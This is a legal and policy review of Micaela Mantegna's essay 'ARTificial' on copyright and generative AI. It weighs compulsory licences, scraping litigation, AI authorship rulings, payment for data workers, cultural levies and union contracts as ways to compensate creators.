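In 1909 Congress feared that the Aeolian company would monopolise piano rolls, because it had signed exclusive contracts with music publishers. Congress gave composers a right over mechanical copies of their music, but once a copyright owner had allowed one such copy, anyone could make their own for a royalty of two cents each. Musicians still record cover versions under a later version of this compulsory licence. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, with royalties set as a share of revenue, so a developer with no revenue would owe nothing. Under a rule like this, wider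 copyright need not do much to protect large companies from competition, though authors would lose the right to refuse.

Voluntary licensing schemes may be a partial solution. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has become the first licensee of a collective scheme for publishers. Payments under the scheme reflect how much an AI product uses a publisher's content in its answers and whether it credits the source. Training on billions of web pages would be harder to license. The ten largest websites held only 23% of a sample of two billion images from LAION, and Cooper and colleagues doubt that a collecting body could cheaply reach the owners of the rest. They suspect it would merely take over the administrative costs from developers and publishers.

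### Biased data, scraping and spillover

Licence fees might also make AI worse. Mantegna expects developers to replace suitable but expensive data with cheaper data, which would make their models less accurate and less fair. The law professor Amanda Levendowski made a similar argument in 2018. Her examples included emails from the energy company Enron, which American regulators published after it collapsed. Researchers used the emails widely because they were easy to get, even though Enron's staff were not representative of the public.

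There is some evidence that licensing would skew the training data. Fewer than one in a thousand entries in LAION-5B carry licence information, and Cooper and colleagues cite research finding that images with stated licences, or whose owners have opted out, differ in subject and quality from the rest. But different data is not necessarily more biased. Mantegna's example of bias is an image generator that produces a blonde white woman when prompted for "the most beautiful person in the world". Developers trained such systems on scraped data, mostly without licences, so free access to data doesn't prevent this bias.

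Mantegna worries that restricting scraping for AI would reopen the question raised in hiQ v. LinkedIn and threaten search engines and other ordinary services. hiQ, a small company, had collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public pages probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking. Mantegna suggests borrowing from net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, so that scraping rules would not single out copyrighted data.

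The essay leaves out how the case ended. Later in 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms of use, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. Website owners can therefore restrict scraping without owning the copyright in what they publish. Reddit, whose users keep the rights in their posts, sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract and on related claims. That October it sued Perplexity and several data companies, alleging that they bypassed technical barriers to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Google brought a similar claim against one of those companies, SerpApi, in December.

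Copyright can keep the web open. In 2024 Judge Alsup threw out X's claims against Bright Data, a scraping company, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. He thought this would give X a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. Weakening copyright over training data might push more websites towards contracts and technical blocks, which have no fair use exception. A study led by Shayne Longpre found that by April 2024, website owners had already barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in one widely used training set.

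Mantegna also fears that rules written for generative AI would spread to other kinds of AI, such as diagnostic systems or teaching tools for neurodivergent children. Privacy law already governs most medical records, and the US Copyright Office considers non-commercial research likely to be fair use. The risk is greater for commercial tools that learn from textbooks or medical journals, because publishers could charge for training or refuse to allow it.

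An AI case that narrowed fair use would also set a precedent for parodists, teachers and others with far less money than OpenAI. The ROSS case shows how a ruling on one use might affect another, in this case from a search tool to generative AI. The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360 reported, but Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects its reasoning to matter in such cases. The decision binds only the federal courts under the Third Circuit, which cover Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A precedent can also widen fair use, as the Google Books decision did, so Mantegna's argument is more a reason to worry about losing a case than a reason to keep the question out of court.

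### Source indifference and the public domain

Mantegna thinks that if copyright governs a model's inputs, it must also deal with its outputs. She starts with Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co., a 1903 Supreme Court case about circus posters. A printer had copied the posters and argued that mere advertisements did not deserve copyright. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed, warning that it would be dangerous for lawyers to make themselves "final judges of the worth of pictorial illustrations".

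Mantegna derives a principle she calls "source indifference" from this idea of aesthetic neutrality. Copyright requires originality, which includes a small amount of creativity, but judges should not rank works by merit. If nobody can tell a human picture from an AI one, judges have no good reason to call only the human picture creative, and the law should treat the two alike.

The factual premise has become more plausible. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, non-expert readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a person or by ChatGPT only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The legal step is harder to defend. Holmes told judges not to grade art, but he also wrote that even a modest work contains something that is "one man's alone". This suggests he valued the posters partly because people had made them. Copyright often treats identical works differently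 because of their origins. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never read Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow wrote the same poem would have a copyright in it. Someone who copied the poem from Keats would have no copyright in the copy.

In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă also considers AI-generated works that look just like human ones, and argues that if anyone counts as their author under American law, it is the AI. But Motoarcă would leave these works in the public domain because they lack the historical character of traditional art.

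Mantegna also wants to protect the public domain. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, and in most countries it lasts at least fifty years after the author's death. If AI output qualified, companies could claim pictures, tunes and stories faster than people could make them. Cooper and colleagues call generating as much as possible in order to own it "copy-mining". This is technically easy. By 2020 the lawyer Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin had generated more than 68 billion short melodies, which they gave to the public to discourage lawsuits over simple tunes. Old works would stay in the public domain. A musician who independently wrote a claimed melody would not infringe, but might have to prove in court that they had never heard it.

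These two concerns conflict. If the law disregards the source of a work, AI output that is original enough should get copyright, which would lead to many new claims. Denying it copyright would let the public use it freely, but the law would then have to distinguish works by their source, which Mantegna considers unjustified. She proposes not using copyright to regulate generative AI at all, so that no court has to decide whether a machine is creative.

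This only partly works. If human work has copyright and AI output doesn't, somebody still has to tell them apart. Only abolishing copyright for both would satisfy source indifference and keep AI output free, and Mantegna doesn't propose that. Copyright also doesn't have to cover both training and output, though she suggests it does when she says that one cannot "cherry pick" which parts apply. A court can hold a developer liable for copying books and also hold that nobody owns the model's output.

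American law now requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his "Creativity Machine", and named the machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023. Thaler's appeal was pending when Mantegna wrote. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit also ruled against him, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The court noted that the Copyright Act measures protection by an author's lifetime and lets heirs inherit rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling stands, but the justices could still take up the question in another case, according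 to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

Thaler named the machine as sole author, so his case offers little guidance on people who use AI as a tool. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), they can own what they contribute, including their own text or drawings, their changes to AI output, and a creative arrangement of it. With current tools, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its author, no matter how many they write. The month it published the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected and combined many AI-generated parts. A Beijing court was more generous in 2023, finding that a user's prompts and adjustments had earned him copyright in a picture.

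The American rule protects the public domain in principle, but it relies on artists to be honest about their use of AI. Cooper and colleagues point out that no tool can reliably identify every AI-made element in a finished song or image. Artists would have to keep records of each use of AI, and those records would only reduce their rights. An artist who has lost track, or who would rather own the whole work, can deny having used AI. Mantegna's point about indistinguishable works is therefore stronger as a warning about enforcement than as a principle of law.

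### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The same disagreement became a public quarrel in January 2026, when nearly 1,000 artists signed an advertisement in the New York Times under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation". They accused AI companies of theft and urged them to negotiate licences. The organiser, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition that includes artists' groups, the Authors Guild and the record industry's trade association.

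Hogg and Garcia (2026), in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, reply much as Mantegna would. They work for two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and Public Knowledge. They ask whether the alleged theft lies in the scraping, the training or the output, since each raises different legal questions. They expect that if Congress treated training as theft, media conglomerates with large catalogues and technology companies that can afford them would gain at the expense of start-ups, researchers, small publishers and working artists. As an example of how copyright owners have used their existing powers, they recall that in 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, and then fought the child's mother in court.

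IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* calls the two groups proxies for "Big AI" and dismisses their examples as old and selective. Its main argument is that independent artists can't bargain if developers don't need a licence, because the artists then have no control over training and nothing to sell. It adds that practical ways to license small creators' work in bulk already exist, but that developers won't use them while they insist on training for free.

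Each side accuses the other of using artists as cover, and Mantegna says the same of copyright lobbyists. IPWatchdog is right that a weak bargaining position is better than none, and the Anthropic settlement shows that a legal threat can make a developer pay. But IPWatchdog doesn't name the bulk licensing systems it has in mind or explain why a start-up could afford them. Hogg and Garcia are open to "all forms of compensation" but don't say who would pay, and they oppose any mandate that would turn the internet into "a toll road". A compulsory licence with fees based on revenue would address much of their concern about start-ups and give artists a claim to payment, but artists would lose the right to refuse that the campaign's slogan implies.

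## What would she use instead, and how was the essay received?

In *ARTificial*, Mantegna names universal basic income, taxation, government incentives and culture funds as possible ways to pay people, but she leaves all of them to later work and does not design a replacement for copyright. She hopes for "other methods of consent, attribution, and retribution". "Retribution" here appears to mean payment, as *retribución* can in Spanish, since she writes "compensation" or "redistribution" in similar phrases elsewhere.

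The promised follow-up does not seem to have appeared. The Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Micaela Mantegna*, lists her work and press appearances, ending with the essay. In September 2024 she gave a 20-minute talk with the same main title, *ARTificial*, at Ars Electronica, an arts festival in Austria. The programme describes a session on creativity and AI imagery and doesn't mention alternatives to copyright. Her second book is about the metaverse, according to WIPO's *Micaela Mantegna, the World’s First “Abogamer” Tackles Videogame Law*.

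### Her principles for a replacement

Under fair use, artists and developers have to wait for a judge to decide whether a past use was lawful. Mantegna would prefer clear rules on pay, consent and credit, set in advance and written for creators instead of copyright owners.

Such rules can become outdated. In 1992 Congress put a royalty on digital audio recorders and divided the money among record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers. Seven years later a federal appeals court held that the royalty didn't apply to the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it copied songs from a computer's hard drive, which the law didn't cover. A payment tied to AI training could also become outdated as publishers' deals shift from training to the use of articles in AI answers.

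Mantegna would also draw on human rights, labour, data protection and consumer law, though she does not say what each should do. One example is a California law that, since January 2025, has stopped courts from enforcing contract terms letting a studio use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work, unless the contract gives a reasonably specific description of the use or the performer had a lawyer or a union. The law addresses her worry about standard contracts more directly than a new copyright would, but it protects only voices and likenesses, not an illustrator's pictures.

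Her suggestion of neutrality for scraped data is harder to reconcile with consent. If developers may collect copyrighted and uncopyrighted material on the same terms, an illustrator cannot refuse on the ground that a picture is hers. The comparison with net neutrality is also loose, because net neutrality governs the companies that carry data, not what recipients do with it. A neutral rule might well protect search engines and researchers, but artists would need another way to refuse, and Mantegna doesn't propose one.

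### Artists and data workers

Mantegna wants a single scheme to pay everyone whose labour goes into AI models, including the data workers who label, clean and moderate the material used to build the models. Many of these workers live in poorer countries and earn very little. She cites a January 2023 Time magazine investigation that found Kenyan workers were paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

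Mantegna calls her argument "unfair stratification". OpenAI says it cannot train leading models without copyrighted works, and she replies that it cannot make them usable without data workers either. If both kinds of labour are indispensable, a law that requires payment only for creative work ranks creative workers above data workers and adds to the stigma data workers face.

Mantegna is right that most data workers could not be paid through copyright. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court held that the work a telephone company had put into its alphabetical listings did not entitle it to copyright in them, because copyright requires originality. A worker who labels a paragraph as violent has no better claim to copyright in the label.

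But some data workers write model answers for chatbots to imitate, and those can be original enough for copyright. The workers still gain nothing from that copyright if their contracts give the rights to the client. Likewise, Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes in the ROSS case, but Thomson Reuters owned the copyright. In both cases the benefit goes to whoever owns the rights, so Mantegna's earlier point about authors and owners explains the problem better than a ranking of creative over routine work.

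The fact that both groups are indispensable is also a weak reason to treat them alike. Data workers agreed to a job and were paid too little for it, whereas most artists never agreed to the use of their work. Paying the artists would not cut a moderator's wages. A moderator who reads descriptions of abuse all day may need counselling and shorter shifts more than a share of a fund. A uniform scheme could recognise both groups without addressing the specific harm done to each.

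Data workers also have intermediaries. Time reported that OpenAI agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 per hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Labour law can sometimes apply to a contractor's client. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators employed by Sama could sue Meta in Kenya, which Meta had disputed.

### Basic income

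Ireland has tried something close to the first item on Mantegna's list. In 2022 it began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and in October 2025 the government announced a permanent successor. Taxpayers fund the scheme and the money goes directly to the artists, so publishers don't take half and nobody has to trace whose work was used.

The Irish scheme does less to meet Mantegna's other aims. AI companies help fund it only through ordinary taxes, and most applicants got nothing. It also covers only artists, which creates the same stratification she criticizes in copyright. Extending it to everyone in Ireland would still leave out the moderators in Nairobi.

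### Levies and statutory licences

According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, wants a levy on the revenue of every company that markets or operates AI models commercially in Europe, wherever it is based. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Like Mantegna, Mensch thinks opt-outs are unworkable.

A fund like this does not need to trace whose work trained the models, because it does not try to pay those people. That makes it poor compensation for past use, but the $1 billion that would pay 43 cents a picture could instead fund 50,000 grants of $20,000. Somebody would have to choose the recipients, though, and film producers and publishers are likely to be better at applying than freelance illustrators.

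The Amsterdam law professor Martin Senftleben would put the levy inside copyright law. His *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* bases it on the income authors lose when AI systems replace them. That loss is much the same harm as Judge Chhabria's market dilution, but no author would need to prove it in court. AI companies would pay the levy, and collecting societies, which gather fees for many authors at once, would have to manage the money.

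Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia start from training instead. In *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023), they propose a statutory right to payment, similar to a compulsory licence and modelled on the levy on private copying. When West Germans began taping music at home, composers could not find out who was copying what, and in 1964 the country's highest civil court rejected their collecting society's attempt to have buyers of tape recorders identified. The Copyright Act of 1965 allowed the copying and imposed a levy on the recorders.

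Levies have coped with untraceable copying for sixty years, but they have been worse at keeping the money from intermediaries. Publishers in Germany and Belgium took a share of the copying levies, often half, until courts ruled in 2015 and 2016 that they had no right of their own to it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive then allowed countries to restore the publishers' share. Germany did so in 2021, but reserved at least two-thirds for authors. American law similarly fixes the split for internet radio, with 45% for the featured performers and 5% for session musicians and singers. Neither share passes through the record label.

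As with the neighbouring right for the press, the money will get past intermediaries only if the law sets the workers' share. Radio has the further advantage that a station can report the songs it played. A chatbot's owner can't list the books behind a sentence, so a collecting society would have to divide the money by a cruder measure, such as sales or the number of works in the training data. As with any compulsory licence, authors could not refuse to let their work be used.

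### Union contracts

Hollywood's unions negotiated terms on AI with employers, without any change to copyright. Under the contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike, studios could not make a writer use AI, or treat AI-generated text as source material in order to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Actors won a right to consent to digital replicas. If a studio used a replica made during an actor's employment on a film, it had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

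These terms require no tracing, because they tie pay to a job or a recognisable person. They also bind the companies that Mantegna compares to bullies. In video games, the industry she knows best, the agreement of July 2025 followed a strike of nearly a year and went further on consent by letting performers suspend their permission for new AI material during a strike. This directly addresses her worry about peer pressure, because an actor who would not dare refuse alone can refuse along with everyone else.

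The contracts do little about AI training by companies that didn't sign them, such as OpenAI, which took no part in the 2023 negotiations. The writers' union only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful. Most illustrators, novelists and translators in the United States can't bargain collectively in the same way because they are freelancers, and competition law may treat freelancers who agree on prices as a cartel.

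In *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators*, Doctorow would change the law to let workers bargain across a whole industry. He expects a new right over training to fail because publishers, picture agencies and game studios already own huge amounts of training data and would license it to make models that let them pay workers less. In *Labor Not Property*, published by Verso Books, Parker and Goldenfein also support artists' resistance to AI companies but think it is a mistake to base it on property.

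Data workers can also bargain collectively, because joining a union, unlike claiming copyright, doesn't require original work. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly through contractors, voted in Nairobi to form a union. Getting a contractor to negotiate is harder, particularly when its client can move the work to another country.

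### Reception and similar arguments

*ARTificial* has received little response, and a sustained scholarly reply is hard to find. The Berkman Klein Center posted a short notice when the essay came out, quoting the line about "retribution". Private Law Theory, a blog that lists new scholarship, carried the abstract, and in March 2025 the Digital Scholarship blog reprinted the essay's passage on dividing credit among 5.85 billion works.

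A university ethics course used the essay as a case study in autumn 2025, and two of the students' posts are online. According to *INFO Blog 2* (2025), nearly everyone in class agreed that AI companies should have to compensate copyright holders, a view that overlooks Mantegna's distinction between copyright holders and artists. *Info Blog #2* (2025) favours basic income and taxation, two of the remedies she lists but does not develop.

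Others have made similar arguments at greater length, including Carys Craig, a Canadian law professor. *The AI-Copyright Trap* (Craig, 2025) warns policymakers against the "mistaken conviction" that copyright is the best tool for supporting human creators. Craig thinks relying on copyright would satisfy a few powerful interests, harm the more vulnerable people drawn to it, and be practically impossible to undo. Like Mantegna, she expects licensing costs to protect the largest AI companies.

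Mantegna's objections from the artist's side are mostly practical, so better contracts, cheaper courts and good tracing would weaken them. Craig also rejects the reasoning that if something has value, somebody must have a property right in it, and those reforms would not weaken that objection. It does not seem to count against Mantegna's claim that data workers deserve a share because models depend on them, since she asks for pay on their behalf, not ownership.

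Several scholars would keep copyright but change what it does. Geddes (2026) accepts that imitation by AI makes it harder for artists to control their personal brands and for buyers to find authentic work. Geddes argues that Congress should respond by strengthening artists' right to credit, not by making infringement easier to prove. This would protect artists' reputations without giving them more control over what others create. Crediting every influence on an image would be difficult because those influences are hard to trace, but when a user types an illustrator's name into a prompt, the company knows whom to credit.

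In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) take nearly the opposite approach to Mantegna's. They fear that artists with a distinctive style will be unable to sell new work once cheap substitutes are available, and they propose a "learnright", a new right for copyright holders over the use of their works in machine learning. It would settle in advance whether developers need permission, which Mantegna also wants. Because the right would belong to the copyright holder, a publisher could demand it in the same contract as the other rights.

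The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Developments in the Law* treats copyright as one protection among several. It compares creative groups with different legal protections and argues that each can learn from the others. The comparison suits a field in which screenwriters have a union contract, recording artists have a statutory share of internet radio royalties, and most illustrators have neither. Until those illustrators get a similar protection, a copyright claim may be their only leverage.
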